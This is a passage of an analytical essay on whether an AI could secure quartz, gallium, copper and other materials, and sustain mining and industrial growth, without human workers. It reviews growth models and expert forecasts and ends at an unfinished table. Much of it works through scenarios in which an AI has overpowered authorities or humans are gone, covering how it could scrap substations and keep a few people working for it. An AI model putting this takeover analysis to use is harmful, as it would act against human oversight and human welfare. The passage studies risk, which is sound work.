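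Two companies produce the quartz around Spruce Pine. According to Konvoy, the companies' two mines supply 70 to 90 percent of the world market, and a storm in 2024 disrupted deliveries by washing out a railway line. Goodin gives no market share but ranks the United States as the leading producer, ahead of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia. In April 2025 China announced reserves of more than 35 million tons. Quartz from these reserves reached a purity of 99.995 to 99.998 percent in early tests, compared with over 99.999 percent at Spruce Pine. It therefore has at least two to five times as many impurities and would need further purification for the most demanding uses.

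An AI would need little of this quartz. Suppose a megawatt of AI hardware takes 200 large wafers, including those for memory chips. The wafers weigh 128 grams each, or 26 kilograms in total. If wafer makers lose four fifths of the silicon they melt, they have to melt 128 kilograms. If a kilogram of quartz crucible is enough to melt five kilograms of silicon, each megawatt takes about 26 kilograms of quartz. Hardware drawing 10 gigawatts would then take 256 tonnes, or 51 tonnes a year if the chips last five years.

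Goodin estimates that American companies sold about 100,000 tonnes of high-purity quartz in 2025. One month of those sales would last the fixed population more than 160 years. If only a tenth of that month's quartz were good enough for chip-making crucibles, the usable tenth would last 16 years. The doubling population would use up the month's supply in five years and the usable tenth in two.

Goodin writes that high-purity quartz has no *economic* substitute for most uses, which leaves room for expensive ones. One is cultured quartz, which is grown in factories. It costs about $200 a kilogram before further processing, compared with 50 cents to $12 for high-purity quartz. The 26 kilograms per megawatt in the example would then cost about $5,000, which is trivial beside the price of the chips. Growing the crystals takes its own plant and usually starts from lascas, a lower grade of quartz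 that has large reserves and comes mostly from Brazil and Madagascar.

Losing Spruce Pine would therefore seriously disrupt chip makers who needed new crucibles within weeks, but it would probably not be a lasting obstacle to an AI. The purification plants are harder to replace than the deposit. Schnebele reports that one American plant, despite having workers and quartzite, announced at the end of 2024 that it would stop making polysilicon because it could not meet its customer's requirements for quality and volume.

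### Metals that come out of other ores

Refiners recover gallium as a by-product, mainly of processing aluminium and zinc ores, and they get germanium from zinc ore and coal, according to the IEA. An AI that needed a few dozen tonnes of gallium would therefore have to process a great deal of aluminium ore or take over a plant that already did. China refines 95 percent of the world's gallium, so most of the suitable plants are there.

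Relying on scrap would make it harder to get metals that are by-products of ore. Melting old aluminium yields no new gallium, because the gallium came out when the ore was first refined. For every 1,000 tonnes of copper, mines also recover about 72 tonnes of zinc, 12 of cobalt and 11 of molybdenum, according to S&P Global, along with traces of tellurium and tin. An AI that got all its copper from old wiring would need another source for these metals.

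Andy Home, a Reuters columnist, argues in *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect* that gallium and germanium are more likely than copper to delay data centres. He is writing about Western companies, which have had trouble buying both since China restricted exports in 2023. An AI that controlled the Chinese refineries would not have this problem. It might also avoid some uses of these materials, for instance by replacing gallium power electronics with less efficient silicon ones. Germanium is harder to replace in high-performance optical fibre, where the IEA lists few alternatives to it.

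Rare earths matter more for the robots than for the chips. A humanoid robot may have 30 or more motors, and most of these use strong magnets made with the rare earth neodymium. Ryan Castilloux of the research firm Adamas Intelligence told S&P Global (2026) that ten billion humanoids would take more than 100 times the world's current annual magnet production. By the same ratio, the ten million robots in Lee's example would take more than a tenth of one year's production. That is manageable, and Japanese companies are developing magnets without rare earths.

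### The labour in recycling

An AI that recycled instead of mining would still need physical labour to find old equipment, cut it apart, and sort and refine the metals. According to S&P Global, discarded products contained about 8.4 million tonnes of copper in 2025, and recyclers recovered only half of it. Much of the rest was in landfills, or mixed with other materials in products scattered over millions of homes.

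The Cobre Panamá mine produced about 50 tonnes of copper a year per worker. A person stripping cables and old machines would recover nearly as much, 46 tonnes, if they salvaged 200 kilograms of copper a day and worked 230 days a year. At that rate, supplying the fixed population's 50,000 tonnes a year would take about 1,100 people, or robots that worked as fast, plus the refinery's staff.

The AI could get more metal for the same work by starting with the richest scrap. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026) gives 66 tonnes of copper and 1,030 tonnes of steel per gigavolt-ampere of power capacity for conventional transformers. A large substation with half a gigavolt-ampere of capacity would therefore hold 33 tonnes of copper, as much as 4,700 tonnes of South American ore. If people were gone, many substations would serve only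 empty cities, so the AI could scrap them. It would use up easy sources like these first, and each tonne after that would take more work.

Dismantling requires less care than repair because the robot can destroy the object. It can cut through a rusted bolt instead of loosening it. But careless cutting mixes the metals, which makes them harder to recycle. Clean copper wire, at 99.5 percent purity, can go straight into new products, while mixed wire and tubing at 94 to 97 percent usually has to go through a furnace and a refinery again. Contamination is a bigger problem for steel because ordinary steelmaking cannot remove copper, and too much copper makes the steel crack during rolling.

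Recovered metal must also be made into finished parts. Transformers need grain-oriented electrical steel, which few mills make. Allgood and Hulak report that its limited supply holds back transformer production and that large transformers now take two to three years to obtain. Scrap steel is abundant, so the shortage here is of suitable mills.

### What a mine uses up

Mines and factories depend on each other, as a conflict in the Middle East showed in 2026. The region supplies a quarter of the world's sulphur, which chemical plants turn into sulphuric acid for leaching copper, nickel and cobalt. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), disruption from the conflict raised the price of acid and with it the cost of producing metals. The conflict also interrupted helium production in Qatar, which affected chip factories. An AI could instead get acid from smelters,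 which can make it from the sulphur driven off copper ore, but only if the leaching plant and a smelter were both running.

Most other supplies have a similar chain behind them.

| Supply | Where it comes from | What an AI might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Truck tyres | Rubber plantations, chemical and steel plants | Use conveyors, rail or tracked vehicles |
| Explosives | Ammonia plants, detonator factories | Cut soft rock mechanically |
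| Flotation chemicals, lime | Chemical plants, kilns | Accept lower recovery, leach some ores |
| Grinding balls | Steel mills | Use lumps of hard ore |
| Diesel | Oil wells and refineries | Run electric machines |
| Electricity | Power stations, transformers | Build solar panels and batteries at the mine |
| Spare parts | Foundries, bearing, motor and chip factories | Strip idle machines |

Each substitute only changes which factory the mine depends on. Electric trucks need batteries instead of diesel, and a conveyor needs a rubber belt. Stripping idle machines for parts requires no factory, but the supply of such machines is finite.

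The quantities are small for a fixed population. If it mined the missing 25,000 tonnes of copper a year from ore with 0.7 percent copper, it would dig about 3.6 million tonnes of ore. If it also had to remove twice that much waste rock, it would move a total of 10.7 million tonnes. Four trucks could haul that at the per-truck rate of the Roy Hill fleet. If each truck has six tyres and a tyre lasts a year, the mine would need 24 tyres a year. At a typical quarter of a kilogram per tonne of rock, it would also use about 2,700 tonnes of explosives a year.

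The doubling population would need about 140 such trucks to mine its copper in the first year. By the eighth year it would need 18,000, almost two thirds of the large haul trucks in the world today. It could not run that fleet on leftover tyres, so it would need tyre factories and a source of rubber within a few years.

A small mine needs far fewer tyres than a large one, but it still needs every item in the table. An AI that wanted only 24 tyres a year would have to run a whole tyre plant at a tiny fraction of its capacity, build a much smaller one, or redesign its trucks. Stockpiles would give a fixed population years to do this, though rubber hardens with age and some explosives spoil in storage. A small chip industry would likewise still need its full range of inputs. *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026), by Globaïa, which makes maps of global systems, traces AI hardware through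 13 countries and more than 60 companies.

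## Economic models of growth without human labour

The calculations so far assumed a growth rate and worked out how much metal it would require. A few researchers instead assume that machines do all the work and calculate how fast industry could then grow. Their estimates are close to one doubling a year, and poorer ore barely lowers them. How quickly new mines could open is more contested, and none of the models is a test of whether a mine can run without people.

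### Two rough estimates of how fast robots could multiply

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar on how quickly robots could build more robots. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar assume that physical technology stays as it is today, while AI that can direct machines becomes cheap and plentiful.

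Its first calculation compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

doubling time = value of buildings and equipment ÷ value they add in a year

In 2022, American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, which gives a doubling time of about two years. This figure excludes labour costs, which are roughly half the cost of producing capital, but Davidson and Hadshar think automated factories would more than make up for this by running day and night. Better management by AI might also shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

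The second calculation estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and as well as the best human workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short because of the cost of factories. A manufacturer can now spread that cost over about ten years. If robots doubled every year, each factory would have to pay for itself in one year, so its cost per robot would rise tenfold. That would be possible only if the factory accounted for less than about 16 percent of the robot's price. A two-year doubling is much easier, since the robot earns $480,000 in that time and the factory cost rises only fivefold. Even if the whole $100,000 were factory cost, the robot would cost $500,000,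 only slightly more than it earned. After allowing for cheaper engineering by AI, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate about a year, though they trust this calculation less than the first. Overall, they conclude more cautiously that initial doubling times would be "on the order of a few years".

Both calculations assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Today's economy reinvests about 20 percent, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long, as one of the authors acknowledges in the comments on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*.

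The note also ignores resource limits "for simplicity". According to a footnote, shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have used materials more efficiently, found substitutes and improved their mining. A commenter replied that this record covers four or five tenfold increases in output over 10,000 years. It would therefore be surprising if shortages stopped the next tenfold increase, but not particularly surprising if they stopped growth before output had risen a thousandfold. If output doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years and a thousandfold in ten, so the record is reassuring about only the first few years of such growth.

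Manufacturing data also leave out the factories' suppliers. A car factory buys its steel and electricity at today's prices, and the first calculation does not count the mines and power stations that would have to double along with the factory.

### Counting the whole supply chain

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, filled this gap in 2026 with a series of articles. The first, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, uses input-output tables, the official statistics on how much each industry buys from every other. The 2017 American tables cover about 400 industries and show, for example, how many dollars of electricity go into each dollar of aluminium.

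Binder adds two things to the tables. One is the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, including a share of public roads and water systems. The other is how fast this capital wears out. If nobody consumes or exports anything, the output of each industry has only three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

Industries cannot grow at any rate they like, because each depends on what the others make. In matrix form the balance is

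x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry, A gives the materials used per dollar of output, D the replacements, B the capital and g the growth rate. Only one mix of industries solves the equation with every industry producing something. Its growth rate is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest that the economy can sustain.

An economy with a single product illustrates how the growth rate is calculated. Suppose that producing a dollar of output each year requires 50 cents' worth of machines and buildings, and uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements. That leaves 40 cents to invest. Adding 40 cents to a capital stock of 50 cents is growth of 80% a year.

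Spending on robots and computers then replaces wages. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000 and assumes that it replaces about four workers because it can work around the clock. At $30 an hour, it would do $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, where a server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. One server replaces about 130 workers if an AI worker needs as much computing power as the human brain, using a common central estimate for the brain.

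| How hard the equipment works | Growth with free labour | Growth with robots and computing priced | Growth if both cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the surveys | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, without stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

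The main result is 0.79 a year. The rate compounds continuously, so the doubling time is

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate = 0.69 ÷ 0.79 = 0.88 years

or about ten and a half months. In other rich countries, for which Binder had coarser data and assumed free labour, most rates at present operating hours fall between 0.39 in Germany and 0.68 in France. The same data give 0.54 for the United States.

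The last column also covers slow robots. A $30,000 robot that takes ten times as long as a person costs as much per job as a $300,000 robot that works at human speed, but it needs ten times as much computing per job. Slow, clumsy robots would therefore lengthen the doubling time to 18 months but would not prevent growth. The amount of computing an AI worker needs is less certain, because estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000. If an AI worker needed 100 times the central estimate, a server would replace only one or two people, and growth would be slower than any rate in the column.

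In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and newly smelted and refined metals from 0.6 percent to nearly 7 percent. Each dollar of output would therefore need much more ore than it does now.

The model's mining data are coarse because government statistics give capital for only about 70 groups of industries. A copper mine is therefore assigned the same capital per dollar of output as a gravel quarry. To estimate how much more mines could produce by running longer, Binder starts from a 46-hour working week, which appears to be the average for employees rather than machines. Large mines and oil wells already run day and night, so the model may overestimate how much more they could produce and underestimate the capital they need.

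### What poorer ore does to growth

Fast growth would use up the best deposits first. To estimate the effect, Binder raises the capital that mines and wells need per dollar of output and recalculates the growth rate, starting from 0.79.

| Industry that needs more capital | 2 times as much | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
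| Iron, gold, silver and other ore mining | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Stone, sand and other minerals | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Coal mining | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All of these together | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Metal ores have little effect on growth because mines hold a small part of the economy's capital. In the one-product example, if mines account for 2 of the 50 cents of capital and come to need twice as much, the total rises to 52 cents and growth falls from 0.80 to 0.77. Binder considers increases of two to three times realistic for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings, and about one and a half times for iron and other ores. Together these would cut growth by about 0.02 a year, which adds about eight days to the doubling time.

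Copper is the bulk metal for which ore grade matters most. According to *Part 1*, the world's mines dug ore with about 2 percent copper in 1900 and dig ore with about 0.5 percent today. Binder assumes that the capital needed per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the grade:

capital needed compared with today = today's grade ÷ new grade

Mining and grinding costs rise with the amount of rock, but smelting costs do not, because flotation turns rich and poor ore into much the same concentrate. Published studies depart from this rule in both directions. Fizaine and Court compared 34 metals and found that halving the grade raises energy use across the whole chain, including smelting, by only about half. Research on mining and milling alone found a steeper increase than the rule predicts, because poor ore often needs finer grinding.

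The table applies the rule to economies two, five and ten times the size of today's. The figures for new copper are simple calculations from the 800 million tonnes mined so far, and the grades are those of the poorest ore that mines would have to use.

| Size of economy | New copper, million tonnes | Ore grade | Ore per tonne of copper | Capital compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
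| Twofold | 800 | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 |
| Fivefold | 3,200 | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 |
| Tenfold | 7,200 | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 |

Known reserves of 980 million tonnes would cover the first doubling. A fivefold economy would need more than the 2.1 billion tonnes in all identified deposits, so people or machines would have to find new ones. A tenfold economy would need more than the estimated total of 5 to 6 billion tonnes, which includes undiscovered deposits.

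These estimates of copper needs are probably too high. Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, but S&P Global estimates that only a little over 450 million tonnes is. If doubling the economy takes another 450 million tonnes, growing it tenfold would take about 4.1 billion, and ore grades would fall less than the table shows.

The inverse-grade rule no longer holds in very poor rock. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that scarce metals occur in two ways. In ores with more than about 0.1 percent copper, the metal forms its own mineral grains, which a plant can grind free and float off. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and a plant would have to break down the whole rock chemically to release them. Crossing this mineralogical barrier would multiply the energy needed by an estimated 100 to 1,000. Iron and aluminium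 are so common in the earth's crust that they have no such barrier. In the tenfold case, copper ore comes close to the barrier and is already poorer than the 0.2 percent that *Part 1* gives as the practical limit for grinding and flotation.

An AI would probably switch to aluminium before then. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable in most factories. Replacing a tonne of copper would take roughly half a tonne of aluminium and 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity to smelt it, so the switch would ease a shortage of copper ore if enough power were available.

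Substitution is harder for some minor metals. *Part 1* estimates that an economy ten times as large would need about seven times as much mining capital per tonne of dysprosium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets. Mines would have to process 50 to 100 times as much of other rare earths to get it. A model with 400 industries would not show a shortage of a single by-product such as gallium. Purchases of gallium are too small to have their own row in the tables, though some chips require it.

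Energy is a more serious limit in the model than metal. If oil and gas needed five times as much capital, growth would fall to 0.58 a year, or one doubling every 14 months. Producers have extracted about half of all recoverable oil. Building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of the remaining 1,500 billion, and building an economy five times as large as today's would take more oil than remains.

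Electricity could replace most of this oil, but growth would be slower. At costs projected for 2030, the growth rate is 0.50 with only nuclear power and 0.45 with only solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours does not cover a night, so a purely solar economy would need more batteries and grow even more slowly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* adds that solar panels cannot multiply faster than they generate the energy used to make them.

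### Starting from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already consists mainly of factories, power stations and heavy industry. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates how long today's American economy, which makes mostly consumer goods and services, would take to become one.

In a simple version of the calculation, investors put a fixed share of the country's output each year into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 percent, roughly the share the United States now invests in buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1 percent. Starting small would therefore delay an AI by years rather than decades, if it could buy or take whatever its own factories did not yet make.

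The full version covers 71 industries. At each moment a planner decides how much each industry produces and where to build new capacity, while keeping human consumption at its present level. The planner first expands machinery and metals, whose output doubles within months because it is so small today. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything uses energy.

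| Assumptions | Years to double energy output | Years to quadruple it |
|---|---|---|
| Present operating hours, no construction delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Around the clock, no construction delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Around the clock, half-year delay, half of output saved | 4.3 | 6.6 |

For the most plausible combinations of delay and saving, the first doubling takes four to five years. With a one-year delay and 30 percent of output saved, it takes just under seven years. The second doubling is faster because industry has the right mix by then. If machines run around the clock, the number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years.

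Tearing down shops and houses for their materials would save a few months at most, partly because people still need the buildings and partly because a house contains little that is useful in a factory. If people were gone, nobody would need the buildings, and power stations that now supply homes and offices could supply factories at once. Power generation, the slowest industry in the model, would therefore begin with spare capacity. But there would be no human workers while the robot fleet was small, so an AI would need many robots before it could use that power.

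### Whether new mines could open in time

These models treat a mine much like any other building site, which critics consider a mistake. A company can put a factory almost anywhere, but it has to find ore before it can mine it. S&P Global's annual study, *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), covers 232 deposits discovered since 1990. The 203 that became working mines took an average of 14 years from discovery to production. The other 29 are not yet producing but have feasibility studies, which assess whether a mine would pay. They are expected to take nearly 30 years. The average for all 232 is 16 years.

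Manalo reports that 30 years is five times the lead time of the 1990s, but part of that increase comes from which deposits were counted. A deposit discovered in 1990 or later that was producing by the end of 1999 cannot have taken more than ten years. Slower projects could only enter the statistics later, and the 29 that have not opened are included because they have been slow. Lead times have probably risen, but by less than the comparison suggests. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives an average lead time of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024.

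Crux Investor, an investment website, uses S&P Global data to divide an average of 16.3 years into phases. The table adds a rough judgement of which delays in each phase are physical.

| Phase | Average length | Physical delays | Legal and commercial delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 12.3 years | Drilling, testing ore, designing the mine | Access to land, environmental reviews, waiting for investors or better prices |
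| Feasibility study to construction | 1.7 years | Making large equipment | Permits, lawsuits, loans |
| Construction to first production | 2.3 years | Earthworks, shafts, concrete, starting the plant | Limits on working hours, inspections |

Copper is typical, with exploration and studies taking 12.4 years according to S&P Global. The figures do not separate time spent drilling from time spent waiting.

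A mine takes almost 29 years on average to develop in the United States, according to S&P Global (2024), though this includes projects that have not opened. NAM's *U.S. Develops Mines Incredibly Slowly* reports that the same study puts the average at 27 years in Canada and 20 in Australia. Mining companies use much the same machines in all three countries, so law, politics and finance probably cause most of the difference, although the deposits differ too.

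The Resolution copper project in Arizona faces both legal and physical delays. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and a court blocked a land transfer for the mine in 2025 before letting it go ahead in March 2026. Arizona still has to grant permits for water, air and tailings. An AI that had overpowered the authorities could ignore all of this, but it would still have to reach ore a kilometre underground, which is why Manalo expects construction to take longer than at a typical mine.

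At first, an AI could avoid most exploration by choosing deposits people have already drilled, including the 29 with feasibility studies. Construction would then be the main delay. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder estimates how far robots could shorten it. He removes all legal and administrative time and assumes that robot crews work day and night at the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated. The time needed to get a finished mine or smelter running properly falls to about a third. Some steps have a minimum duration because concrete has to harden and furnace linings have to cure. With these delays in every industry, growth is 0.68 a year instead of 0.79.

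*Part 3* also looks for faster methods that need no new technology. An economy without human workers could drop offices and drivers' cabs, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and go back to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. Binder's central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This estimate is weaker evidence about mining than the first, because Binder did not recalculate the effect of poorer ore. Binder also could not properly compare old and new methods of mining metal ores, because the historical tables group the metals differently.

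One critic of the Forethought note argued that mines take far too long to build to keep up with robots that double in number every year. One of its authors replied that a three-year construction time does not limit growth to one doubling every three years. After three years there would be eight times as many robots, which could build eight times as many mines in parallel. The robots would have to spend more of their time on mines, but mines cost much less than the rest of industry.

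The arithmetic supports this reply for construction. If all mines are the same size and none runs out, steady growth requires

mines in preparation per working mine = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time) − 1

| Lead time | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2.3 years (average construction) | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 7 | 1.8 |
| 16 years (average from discovery) | 65,535 | 255 |

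An AI economy that doubled every year would have about four mines under construction for each one in operation, but it could afford the capital. Binder's method multiplies the cost of capital in an unfinished project by e^(growth rate × average wait). Materials arrive throughout construction, so for a mine that takes 2.3 years to build, the average wait is about 1.15 years and the factor is 2.5. Applying this factor to all mines except coal mines and oil and gas wells would cut growth by only about 0.03 a year.

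With a lead time of 16 years, building mines in parallel cannot keep up with that rate of growth, because it would mean preparing 65,535 deposits for each working mine, and there are not that many. The reply therefore depends on how much of the exploration phase an AI could skip or speed up. More drill rigs can explore more places at once, but geologists use the results of the last holes to choose where to drill next, so exploring a single deposit takes several rounds. The time this takes would begin to matter when known deposits ran short. On Binder's figures, that happens for copper when the economy reaches between two and five times its current size.

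Building mines in parallel also provides no metal until the first ones open. The AI population in the earlier example needs one million tonnes of copper in its first year and twice as much each year after that. If nobody else used copper, existing mines could supply the 16 million tonnes it would need in its fifth year but would fall 9 million tonnes short of the 32 million it would need in its sixth. That shortfall equals the output of 26 mines the size of Cobre Panamá. A year later it would be 41 million tonnes, or 117 such mines. An AI population of fixed size would need none of these mines, but the growing one would have to start building the first 26 before the end of its third year, unless it could fill the gap with scrap.

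### What the models assume about the robots

*Part 1* assumes that robots and AI can replace every worker, including the mechanics and blasting crews at mines. Its model includes a price for robot work but no jobs that robots cannot do, so it cannot be evidence that mines could run without people.

Binder (2026) defends the assumption separately in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, where AGI means AI that can do the work people can do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job would also have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines were physically capable of skilled work long before software could direct them. This supports Cotra's view that robots mainly lack good control, but it is weaker evidence about breakdown repairs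 at mines, which crews still do almost entirely themselves.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), finds the calculations convincing but makes the same distinction. He wrote that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

Binder also considers what would happen if AI could not yet do a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Binder expects that AI would probably have learned to do the remaining tasks by then.

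That argument concerns growth, and it works only while there are people to do the one task in twenty that has not been automated. With the other nineteen automated, the thousand workers who now run one large mine could run twenty, so an AI that kept a few thousand people working for it could get a great deal of ore. If it had no people and the remaining task was essential, all twenty mines would stop.

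## Forecasts of when AI could do without human workers

Informed people disagree by decades about when robots will be able to do every essential job. In their 2026 conversation, Cotra said self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could well come sooner. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are personal judgements, so the reasons behind them matter more than the exact numbers, and both cover the whole industrial system, including chip factories and power stations as well as mines.

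### Why Cotra expects it within ten years

Cotra expects companies to automate the physical work behind AI at the same time as the software work. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so anything that helps build and run chip factories faster would be profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. A robot that met a new problem could search textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

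Clara Collier, the moderator, asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where companies have less reason to train an AI for each job. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could do this work. She compared it with mental work, where programmers first wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess. Later, AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because its training covered a broad range of material. Factory robots and self-driving cars are still specialised, but she thinks the robots that take over mining, construction and repairs will have to be general. If she is right, they would automate common repairs and also those too rare to justify building a specialised machine.

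In her essay on self-sufficient AI, Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology works. She argues that AI companies like new technology, do not face the heavy regulation of many consumer industries, and could buy suppliers that automate too slowly. This argument is more convincing for chip design than for mining. Roy Hill took more than four years to automate its trucks with technology that already worked, and a new owner could not have avoided most of the physical work.

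Cotra also sees a route that does not depend on robots. AI far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research that leads to microscopic, partly biological machines able to copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines might need hardly any mining, so the records of trucks and smelters are weak evidence about this possibility. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way, but it could take decades.

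### Why Lee expects it to take much longer

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world, such as the self-driving cars and delivery robots he has written about for years, have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well enough that he wrote they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, though he suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits all contributed.

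Lee's other example is Waymo, an American driverless taxi company. Ten years ago its software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. The software now works, but Lee still expects Waymo to need years to build enough cars and get permission to run them. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype of a humanoid robot to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable ones.

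Lee also thinks companies will usually stop short of full automation. A robot bolted to the floor costs less than a humanoid and can do most of a job, so a company buys the fixed robot and hires a person to bring it parts and repair it. Once machines do 95 to 99 percent of the work, the company can expand production and keep hiring people for the rest. Driverless mines have followed this pattern so far.

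Lee's last reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover the rest. Mines have tacit knowledge too, such as how crews at Northparkes use water to clean dusty lenses, but rediscovering that would be far easier than restarting a chip factory.

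Binder supports Cotra's side with an argument about robot hands that Lee does not address. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. Crude hands are therefore enough for a lot of skilled work if the mind controlling them is good, although the amputees could still feel forces through the rest of the arm.

Lee and Cotra differ most about when a good enough robot will exist. Lee agrees that growth in manufacturing becomes predictable once it has started. If the scale-up takes 10 to 20 years and his median for self-sufficiency is about 2076, he would expect the first robot with all the necessary abilities around 2056 to 2066. Cotra's forecast requires such a robot within a few years.

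### Dates for mental work and dates for physical work

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects AI to take over mental work very soon. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

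The most important evidence for Lifland and colleagues was an estimate by METR, Cotra's employer, that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Simple extrapolations of several trends then gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the automated researcher.

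These dates are about mental work. An earlier update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), defined the more advanced kind of AI as one that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI could plan a mill reline perfectly and still have no machine able to carry it out.

The AI Futures Project thinks that if companies are close to fully automating AI research, they are probably also close to having robots that can build and run power plants, chip factories and mines. This link is plausible because automated researchers could work on robot control as well as on language models. One critic with industrial experience replied that even folding sheet metal is an extremely hard problem for machine learning, and that new factories would take years to get running. AI also gains practice more slowly in the physical world. It can run thousands of software experiments in a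 day, but a plant relines its mill only a few times a year. Simulation can provide some of the missing practice, as it did for the excavator that learned to dig out boulders.

The interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) suggests a longer gap. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at about human speed in 2027, but his median forecast for full automation is 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil disagrees with him mainly about what happens next, and gives only a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself explosively without more computing power.

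Measurements of what robots do now imply much later dates. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Driving is among the jobs they can do best and general repair among those they can do least, even in highly controlled environments, which matches the experience of mines. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people in only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

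Ability has grown slowly too. Each year, according to Anthropic, robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously could not do. At that rate the share of today's remaining work that robots will have learned is

share learned = 1 − 0.98^years

or 18 percent after ten years and 64 percent after fifty. Cotra's forecast therefore requires a sharp break with the past, and even Lee's median requires faster progress than the historical trend. Better AI could cause such a break, since most of that trend comes from a period when engineers had to program each robot's movements in advance.

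| Forecast by | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
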